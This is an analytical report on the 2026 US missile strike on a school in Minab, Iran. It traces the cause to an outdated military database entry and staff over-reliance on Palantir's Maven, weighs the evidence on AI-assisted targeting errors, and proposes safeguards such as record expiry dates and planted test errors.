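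The New York Times also reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, after the walls had been built and the playground markings had appeared, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. A sharp photograph from 2019 should have shown a school to anyone who looked at it and did not already believe the building was a naval facility.

People who have studied the site disagree about how obvious the change was. Officials told Bloomberg there was clear evidence of it, and the UN mission called the school clearly identifiable. In an article for the news site Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) calls the changes in the imagery subtle. He argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the military label unless they compared current photographs with older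 ones.

### The database behind the target list

The uncorrected entry was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the US military has used since the 1980s and which often relies on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that the database had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs.

The Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing MIDB with a more automated system called MARS, and both are now in use. In a non-public April 2026 version of its targeting doctrine, reviewed by Bloomberg, the Pentagon still treats MIDB as the authoritative source and admits that the many systems involved in targeting do not work together properly. At least two of the tools analysts use to comment on imagery have historically had no connection to MIDB.

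MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, so the entry that marks a site as a target and the entry that should protect it both depend on how well MIDB is maintained. If nobody had recorded the school as a school, this shared-source error would have meant that a search of the no-strike list found nothing wrong, much as the search for embassies did in 1999.

The military knew that its records went out of date. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there with new satellite images and other intelligence. Updating the most important information took more than a year. Staff could not have repeated an effort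 on that scale in the last days of February 2026.

### From the database to the first day's targets

US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, alongside other potential targets, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

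Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how well each served the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry said that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

The time saved could have gone into checking, but the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said the order shortened the time for finalising targets and created a sense of urgency. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying a report from The Atlantic, gives the Pentagon's count as 13,000 targets in the first weeks.

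By the time of the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams that the Biden administration built up after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021 to prevent such errors. Their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, estimating how many non-combatants were present and proposing less risky ways to strike. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Hegseth cut a number of teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 staff in all, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

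Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Restoring the other nine posts would not have helped if commanders still kept the team out. The rules did not require the team to review the site, though such reviews had become routine in recent years.

### The warning that staff expected from Maven

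Officials involved in the inquiry said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. For example, some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about a target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

Such a belief can lead people to assume that no warning means a check was done and found nothing. If staff skipped their own check for this reason, they made an omission error. Skitka's students made similar errors in the flight simulator, but the researchers had told them that the aid could miss events. The Centcom staff seem to have misunderstood what their software did, and clear instructions could correct that more easily than a habit of inattention.

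A Palantir spokesperson denied that it was the company's job to vouch for the data in Maven or to spot flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had been at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information in Maven. They also said that military users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

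Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true, because software can work exactly as the contract requires while its users rely on it for something else. That leaves open who should have corrected the misunderstanding. Some former senior military officials now work for Palantir at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep the software running, but it is not publicly known whether staff ever asked them what Maven checked.

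After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence about a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that the earlier version lacked such a check and that Palantir could build one within months, but they do not show that the company had promised one before February.

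Even the new version of Maven might have missed the school, because the 2019 remark was not in the targeting database. Maven would have needed that remark, a newer image or a public source such as a business directory to catch the error.

### Claude and the question of bias

In the days after the strike, many critics suspected AI, particularly Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. US forces had reportedly used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran.

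Albergotti reports that Maven takes in material from language models such as Claude, which scan and summarise relevant documents. He writes that these models are far from able to make targeting decisions. Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that Claude processed the file on the Minab site. If it did summarise the file, it would probably have repeated the military label unless another document it was given mentioned a school.

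Nobody has reported evidence of a biased algorithm. The school was already recorded as a naval base before the site was entered into Maven, so the error did not require a software misclassification. The military has not disclosed how Maven produced its recommendations, so biased ranking can't be ruled out, but the old record is enough to explain why the school was among the candidates.

### Would any of the checks have stopped the strike?

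Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. A check therefore had to reveal that the site was a school and get that information to someone who could change the list. The judgements in the last column of the table are inferences from the public accounts.

| Check | What happened | Would it have stopped the strike? |
|---|---|---|
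| Copying the 2019 remark into MIDB | Nobody did so | Very probably, if the remark mentioned a school |
| Later reviews of the building | Several took place | Yes, if one had led to a corrected entry |
| Comparing old and recent satellite images | No public account says that anyone did | Probably, because the walls and playground were visible |
| Searching maps and business listings | No public account says that anyone did | Probably, because the school was listed |
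| Searching the no-strike list | Result not public | Only if someone had entered the school |
| Target vetting by intelligence staff | Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear how it handled this one | Possibly, if staff looked beyond MIDB |
| Legal review | A normal step for planned targets | Probably not, if the lawyers relied on the file |
| Review by the civilian-harm team | Did not take place | Uncertain |
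| Automatic warning from Maven | The function was apparently added later | Only with access to newer information |

Searching public sources would have been the easiest of these checks. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. In June, the Pentagon introduced an AI project to automate checks against public sources such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person for review.

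Vetting is harder to judge. It remains optional under US doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for attacks on the first day of a campaign. Vetting covers new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. Staff would have had a good chance of seeing the playground in a new image, but a check limited to recorded disagreements might have found none, because the analyst's remark was in another system.

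Reviewers would normally also have checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti reports that if they saw an anomaly, common practice was to send the target for computer analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel. This is a weakness, because the software that is best at finding small changes is used only after a person has noticed something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested such an analysis for Minab.

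The officials were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site. A specialist who mapped the area from local sources would probably have found a school with well over a hundred pupils, but one who started from MIDB might have mapped the neighbourhood correctly without checking the target itself.

### Three explanations

Albergotti blames human error. Citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, he argues that analysts missed the changes in the images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people.

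Bloomberg's later reports support the first half of this argument by confirming that the faulty record was years older than the military's heavy use of Maven. The second half describes what AI could have done, but the military was already using AI. Maven handled the site, and there are no reports that it flagged a problem. An internet search by software would have helped only if someone had set up the software to run one.

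Albergotti wrote in March, before officials from the inquiry told Bloomberg that people's over-reliance on AI was one of several causes. Despite his headline, the two accounts overlap, since over-reliance is a human failing too. They differ on whether the staff would have checked more carefully without Maven. The officials have not said how many people held the mistaken belief about Maven, or which check they left out because of it, so we cannot tell whether over-reliance removed a check that would have worked or one that would have failed anyway, as happened in Belgrade, where staff without any AI failed to catch the error.

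A third explanation is haste combined with weaker checks. This fits the last days of February, but not the years from 2019 to 2025, when staff reviewed the building several times without wartime pressure. Even in February, there may have been enough time for a basic check. Comparing two images and searching a map for each of 1,000 targets, at 15 minutes per target, would have taken ten analysts just over two twelve-hour shifts. A thorough review takes longer, and the final list may have come too late even for the basic check. But the estimate suggests that the number of analysts mattered as well as the deadline.

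The evidence is strongest for the data error. If someone had corrected the entry in 2019, the site would probably never have reached Maven, however hurried or trusting the staff were in 2026. Without Maven, the site would still have been on file as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although slower work on a shorter list might have kept it out of the first day's strikes. Over-reliance and haste help explain why nobody caught the error in the final days, but public accounts do not show how much each contributed.

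All the sources have interests that could bias their accounts. Palantir has a commercial interest in blaming the data, and military officials may prefer to spread responsibility across software, staffing cuts and political pressure. The officials' account is still the best available on events inside Centcom, because they had direct access to the inquiry and some of what they said reflects badly on the military.

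### Negligence or recklessness?

The fullest public assessment so far comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts that the UN Human Rights Council established in 2022. In a September 2026 report, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. It also found no sign that anyone had used the school for military purposes.

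According to Gulf News, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the neighbouring base. If that is right, the weapons worked as planned and the mistake was in the choice of target.

The mission found that the United States had failed in its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". An attacker is negligent if it should have known about a danger but did not, and reckless if it knew of a substantial danger and went ahead. The mission found the United States reckless. CNA quotes the mission's report as saying that US forces struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

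That claim is stronger than Bloomberg's reporting alone supports. According to the officials, the analyst's remark never reached commanders, so commanders may not have known of any specific reason to doubt this building. They almost certainly knew about the general risk, after six years of official criticism of the database and earlier efforts to repair it for other countries. The finding of recklessness may depend on whether knowing that many records were old counts as knowing of a substantial risk to civilians, or whether someone had to know about this site.

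The mission is an investigative body, not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. National and international courts can use its findings. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the State Department said it gave no credibility to the findings. In Gulf News's account, neither offered another explanation of how the missiles came to hit a school.

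President Trump has given several accounts of the strike. In March he suggested Iran might have been responsible, because "other nations have Tomahawks". In June, citing an investigation, he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, which doesn't rule out a finding of recklessness. On July 14 he told Fox News he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

### The unpublished Pentagon report

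Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials involved in the inquiry. By March 5, Reuters had reported that an initial internal review found US forces were likely responsible. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, then ordered a fuller investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The investigators submitted their work in April. In May, Cooper told Congress he was committed to transparency.

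On July 13, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation within a week, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

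In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold back the report until at least after the November 3 midterm elections. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Bloomberg article as published in The Straits Times, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the investigation was continuing and there were no updates. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since then, and on November 22, 72news.ru still described the reasons for the strike as undisclosed.

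A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report on the strike to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. But the House deadline would not start running while the Pentagon still describes the investigation as unfinished.

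## Does AI assistance lead to more mistakes than human judgement alone?

A real case shows how a decision went with AI or without it, never both. Nobody can rerun February 2026, for example, with the same Centcom staff but without Maven. Controlled experiments outside war suggest that people usually decide somewhat better with AI than alone, but no public evidence shows whether this is true of targeting. Even if it is, an army that uses the time AI saves to attack more targets can end up making more mistakes.

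### The arguments on each side

Project Maven began in 2017 because drones were recording more video than people could watch, leaving much of the footage from America's wars unanalysed, according to AI Directory. Software can search all of it, as thoroughly in the tenth hour as in the first. The review of Manson's book in Lawfare describes a live US raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Software can also compare every site on a list with older images, a dull job that people tend to skip, and some think this would have exposed the error at Minab. A small staff could then review as much material as a large one, or a large staff could examine each case more closely.

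Critics can accept all of this and still expect more mistakes. Commanders may use the saved time to add targets rather than checks, and may cut staff because the software seems able to do their work. A faulty model also produces the same errors at every headquarters that uses it. And noticing a person in the bushes is a different task from working out who the person is, and the most serious errors tend to arise in the second task.

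### Error rates and total errors

The two sides of this debate often measure different things, one the error rate and the other the total number of mistakes. If software halves officers' error rate but they choose ten times as many targets, they make five times as many mistakes. To keep the total unchanged, the software would have to cut the error rate to a tenth of its original level, for example from 10 to 1 per cent.

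Whether the total number of mistakes or the error rate matters more depends on what would have happened without the software. If an army will keep fighting until it has destroyed 900 enemy posts, it needs 1,000 strikes at an error rate of 10 per cent, of which 100 are wrong. At 5 per cent it needs about 947, of which 47 are wrong. With a fixed goal, better software roughly halves the number of wrong strikes, and working faster only ends the fighting sooner. The fivefold increase happens when the number of targets staff could process had been limiting the army's strikes, and software removes that limit.

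Real wars probably fall between the two. Some targets, such as missile launchers, exist in a fixed number that an army would attack anyway. But a list of suspected fighters can grow whenever headquarters lowers a threshold, as Abraham's source B. said happened in Gaza. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. At that volume, even an error rate of 1 per cent, well below the rates in most of the experiments on human judgement, would mean 135 wrong strikes.

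### Somalia before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn*, a November 2026 investigation for Airwars, the journalist Namir Shabibi (2026) looked for an effect of AI assistance in a real campaign. He compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. The Intercept published the same article as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

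To count the dead in Somalia, Airwars combines official US statements with local and international news reports, photographs, videos and social media posts, as The Intercept (2020) explained when the group first released such data. The group doesn't rely on the military's own count. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, and the last row follows from the first two.

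| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

About 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to the higher toll per strike. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60.

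The rise in the share of strikes that caused harm, from one in seven to just over one in five, could be due to chance. About nine of 64 strikes caused harm in the first period, and about 31 of 153 in the second. With numbers this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. Researchers would need nearly 700 strikes in each period to reliably detect a real rise from one in seven to one in five. The increase in the number of strikes is too large to attribute to chance, but Maven was not the only thing that changed between the two periods.

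Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each change could have produced more strikes, more harm per strike or both. Some of the "before" period already fell under the new policy, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

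Other evidence suggests that such rules matter. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on a review of 884 air operations, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism. The review linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm that person may accept. It used Airwars data too, so it is not an independent check on the counts.

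It is also unclear how much the military used Maven in those two years. According to the Lawfare review, special operators who received the early software, apparently in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it, and only later found its detections helpful. Strikes during that time would count as "after Maven" although Maven had no part in them. The number of strikes that did use it remains classified, and the military may not have a record. In March 2026 a US spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

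A strike in April 2018 that killed a woman and her small daughter illustrates the difficulty. The people who ordered it had mistaken the two for one adult man. The Intercept (2023) later published the Pentagon's investigation. The strike counts as an "after" case, but no role for Maven in it has become public, and people can easily make this mistake unaided.

The way Airwars counts deaths adds another uncertainty. Its minimums for the four years add up to 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the entire campaign since 2007. That range includes only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair, so the four-year figures probably include weaker allegations. Local reports allege far more deaths, 244 to 407 in all, while US forces have confirmed five. If local reporting improved after 2017, recorded deaths could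 have risen faster than actual deaths.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support that. The data would look much the same if Maven had made strikes slightly safer while looser rules made them more dangerous. Asked about the findings, Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply contains no figures to support this.

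### The van at Barisha

During the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most US surveillance was trained on his compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, the detection software Maven picked up a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

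The military rejected Barakat's claim that they were civilians. Its 14-page review concluded that the men had shown "hostile intent" by failing to heed warning shots. Helicopters had fired those shots only seconds before the strike, according to a Just Security article whose author works for Airwars. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reported that the military found no weapons. The Pentagon's documents also cite secondary explosions as a sign that the van carried weapons or explosives, which Common Dreams calls untrue. The Pentagon later reopened the case but has never released the result. Barakat told NPR (2024) that he was still waiting for an acknowledgement and could not find work.

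A test of Maven's detections would record no error at Barisha, because there was a van and the software detected it. People made the disputed judgement, about who was inside and what they intended, within moments. But without the detection they might have had no judgement to make, and the van might have driven on. The software therefore helped to cause two civilian deaths, which a test of its detections would not count. If the van had carried fighters coming to defend the compound, though, the same detection could have saved American soldiers.

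### The car in Kabul

On August 29, 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul that did not involve Maven killed Zamarai Ahmadi, a 43-year-old aid worker, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

Three days earlier a suicide bomber had attacked the crowds at Kabul airport, and US forces expected another attack. Intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city, and Ahmadi drove one. Drone crews and analysts followed him for about eight hours and interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. They believed he was loading explosives, but the containers probably held water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that it resulted from execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the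 tendency to interpret new information to fit existing beliefs. Said found that video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He found no violation of law.

Software that searches video for people might have pointed out the child. It seems less likely that it could have corrected the main mistake, because the video did not show what the containers held. A system told to look for a white Corolla making suspicious stops could also have given a high score to a car the analysts already suspected. After this strike, as after Barisha, the Pentagon claimed that secondary explosions showed the vehicle had carried explosives. Common Dreams reports that this claim was false too.

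In Kabul, people made a fatal misidentification over many hours with no AI involved. The Barisha case shows that AI can lead people to a similar decision that they would not otherwise have faced. We can't determine from these cases which happens more often. Investigators and journalists look into strikes that appear to have gone wrong, but when an officer cancels a strike because software detected a child, there is usually no public record.

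### Experiments on people, AI and both together

Outside war, researchers can directly compare people's performance with and without AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people using AI. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by their typical spread.

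People using AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people using AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

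The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. In one group of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people used AI to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds, and the AI was equally accurate at both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

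People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong. People judging the reviews did little better than guessing, and often made the AI's answers worse by overruling it. Across all the experiments, when people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

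An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as language models. The researchers used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People using AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments. When the researchers removed eight experiments with unusual results, it shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

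In the update, smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Both analyses compare the combination with either people alone or AI alone, whichever scored higher. This tends to favour a score that was high partly by chance, so the combination's shortfall may be slightly exaggerated.

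For targeting, the comparison with people alone is more relevant, because an army that accepts its legal duty to have people judge an attack cannot hand the decision to software. AI assistance looks helpful on that comparison. The finding about relative skill is also mildly encouraging if analysts are still better than the software, as they were in the one public test of Maven. That test is old, though, and Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first Maven models did far worse in unfamiliar terrain, with a detection accuracy below 30 per cent and at times below 10.

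The experiments leave out most of what critics of AI targeting worry about. Participants with and without AI typically judge the same kinds of case, so the experiments do not test what happens when AI leads a commander to want ten times as many decisions. Researchers also usually know the correct answers, while in war a false record can mislead the software, the officer and whoever later checks the decision. And an average over essays, diagnoses and hotel reviews is a poor guide to how large any benefit would be in choosing what to bomb. The results varied so widely that Vaccaro and colleagues warn against applying the average to any particular use.

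### A study that could answer the question for targeting

An army could randomly assign officers to four groups and have them work through past cases whose true nature is known. The cases would need to include civilian buildings that once looked military, and about the same proportion of outdated records as the real database.

| | Every group member judges the same 100 cases | The group processes as many cases as it can |
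|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | Error rate of human judgement | Total mistakes at human speed |
| Officers with software | Whether software improves each decision | Whether the improvement outweighs the extra volume |

Comparing the two groups in the left-hand column would settle the argument about error rates, and comparing the two in the right-hand column would show how the total number of errors changes. Running the software alone on the same cases would provide the third measurement that Vaccaro and colleagues require. The exercise should last weeks, so that officers get used to good advice before the software fails. Missed military sites would also have to count as errors, since a group could avoid hitting civilians by approving no targets.

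Such a study would need about 900 judgements in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Nine officers per group judging 100 cases each would not be enough, because the result would depend too much on which officers were chosen. Several dozen per group would be safer. Building the archive would probably cost the most, since someone has to find out what each site really was.

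An exercise still could not reproduce the pressure of a war, so the army would also need evidence from real operations. It could draw lots to decide which headquarters receive a new tool first. Any change in the rules would then affect headquarters with and without the tool at the same time, a safeguard the Somalia comparison lacks. Every strike file would have to record whether and how the software contributed. Independent investigators would examine a random sample of strikes, including those nobody had complained about, without knowing which ones had involved the tool.

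The United States has largely missed the opportunity to compare strikes made with and without Maven as a whole. If the software supports almost every strike, hardly any unassisted strikes are left for comparison. But new functions can still be tested by giving them to half of the headquarters first, as could have been done with the checks for inconsistent intelligence that Palantir added after Minab.

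## Which safeguards catch these errors, and what do they cost?

The functions that Palantir added to Maven after Minab check for outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They would not help a model recognise tanks in snow, or stop an officer from approving a target without looking at it. Each kind of failure needs its own safeguard, and the evidence for these safeguards is uneven. Most trials concern the person who receives the advice, and most took place in medicine or online.

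### Keeping records up to date

The simplest defence against stale records is to give each one an expiry date. Once that date passes, the software stops proposing the site as a target until someone has examined new evidence. Suppose again that 1 per cent of 1,000 sites change use each year, and that each check takes 30 minutes.

| Entries expire after | Checks per year | Hours per year | Wrong entries at any time |
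|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 143 | 71 | 34 |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 500 | 5 |

The shorter limit costs about 430 extra hours a year, or 15 hours for each wrong entry it removes.

Busy staff could defeat the rule by renewing old entries with a click, so the software should require a source more recent than the last check. But a protected site should not lose its protection when its entry expires. A school, for example, should stay on the no-strike list until someone shows that the building is no longer a school.

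Displaying the source and age of each label would take almost none of a reviewer's time. The officer in the dental clinic case would see "aerial and trucks, one satellite photograph, use not confirmed since" beside the label, instead of clicking twice to find the date. No published trial appears to have tested such a display on targeting staff. The display could backfire, since Chanda's physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when they found its citations convincing.

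A link between databases could have carried the analyst's 2019 remark about the Minab site into the official entry. But links can also spread a shared-source error by copying one mistaken observation into several databases. To prevent this, every copy has to cite the original observation.

Software can also compare each site with a recent image and a public map. Suppose 68 of 1,000 sites have changed use, and the comparison raises an alert for 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Of the 154 alerts, 61 are justified. Analysts can check all the alerts in 77 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000 sites, but they miss seven sites that have changed. The clinic could easily be one of the seven if the dentists did not change the outside of the building.

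In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested automatic checks on six AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The agents wrote clinical documents from invented patient records, and software checked each entry before saving it. In nearly half of the case versions, one record contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as an outdated report or the wrong side of the body.

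| Checks before saving | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules, for example that a cited source exists and is current | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a second language model that compares the entry with the sources | 13.2% |

The full set of checks removed about a third of the serious errors. The fixed rules alone may have had no effect, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. About two-thirds of the entries the checks blocked would have done no harm.

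The agents had opened the misleading record in 83 per cent of runs, whether or not they went on to make an error. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the agents misjudged the information rather than missed it. Officers could fail in the same way, although this evidence comes from agents. Linking the databases would have shown a reviewer the 2019 remark, but the reviewer would still have had to believe it over the official entry.

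### Testing the model where it is likely to fail

Testing a model separately for each group of people in each operating condition takes many cases. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, its developer can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 1 per cent, but only for the kind of case tested. An army that wants the same assurance for four groups of people in five kinds of terrain needs 20 such sets, or 6,000 cases.

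Someone also has to establish the right answer to each case from evidence outside the database. At two hours a case, this would take 12,000 hours, roughly a year's work for six people. They can do most of it before a war, though they would need new cases if conditions changed. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegate at UN talks on autonomous weapons argued that the risk of algorithmic bias calls for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Cases for such tests are much harder to collect than clear peacetime photographs.

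Auditing the label means checking whether the model predicts what its users want to know, and it can take far less work. In the hospital study, changing what the model predicted removed most of the measured bias. For a targeting model, a lawyer and an analyst could read a few hundred training examples marked "fighter" and count how many describe police officers or clerks.

The threshold should follow from a stated view of how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a building is military, *L* the harm of striking a civilian building and *B* the harm of leaving a military one alone. A strike has an expected harm of (1−*p*)*L*, and holding back has an expected harm of *pB*. The strike does less harm only if

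*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

In the clinic case, headquarters set the threshold at 0.80. If the scores were true probabilities, this would mean treating a strike on a clinic as only four times as bad as missing a communications post, whether or not anyone intended it. If headquarters considered the strike 99 times as bad, it would have to set the threshold at 0.99.

The formula cannot replace the legal test in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. Under that article, attackers must presume in cases of doubt that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. Analysts can use a threshold to decide which buildings to look at first, but a score above it does not remove doubt about how a building is being used.

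### Getting people to judge for themselves

Designers can make people think before they see the software's answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compares two ordinary displays that explained the AI's advice with three cognitive forcing designs, which showed the advice only after people had answered, only on request or only after a wait. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), having people decide first reduced over-reliance, but they disliked it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the strictest designs improved decisions most and frustrated users most.

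Requiring people to write their own response before they see the AI's does not always work. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* reports its own trial of this method, using a language model that sometimes made things up. The method did not offset the harm from the model's errors. Participants found it too much effort, and relied on the model more once they no longer had to write first. The paper recommends requiring this step only when the AI is not highly confident. That would be a poor rule for targeting, because a model using an outdated record can be confident and wrong.

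Writing down a first judgement also takes time. At one minute per building, it adds about 17 hours to a review of 1,000 buildings, but headquarters can then order new images wherever the officer's judgement differs from the software's result.

The evidence for explanations is weaker, although they are popular with designers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance and can increase it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes an exception in the same literature, which is that explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. The message "new playground markings, north side" beside two dated photographs would meet that condition, but a list of the 20 features that contributed most to a score of 0.83 would not.

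An explanation helps only if people look at it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment in which intensive care doctors received safe and deliberately unsafe treatment advice. They looked longer at the unsafe advice, but didn't spend longer on the explanations that came with it. However, each scenario had the same explanation whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so the doctors might have gained little by reading more.

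Training has had partial success at best. In Skitka's study, it reduced students' commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not their omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but nobody has shown that training explains the difference.

### Second reviewers and planted errors

A second reviewer helps most when working from a different source of information. In the earlier example, 40 of 50 errors lay in a record that everyone trusted, so two reviewers who relied on that record let about 40 errors through. If the second reviewer instead works from a new image and catches 80 per cent of the errors the first reviewer missed, about eight get through. Both kinds of review can take the same number of hours, but the new image also costs money and requires satellite time.

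Headquarters can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors among the real recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests a version of this for hospitals, using simulated cases in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong. Airport security services already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

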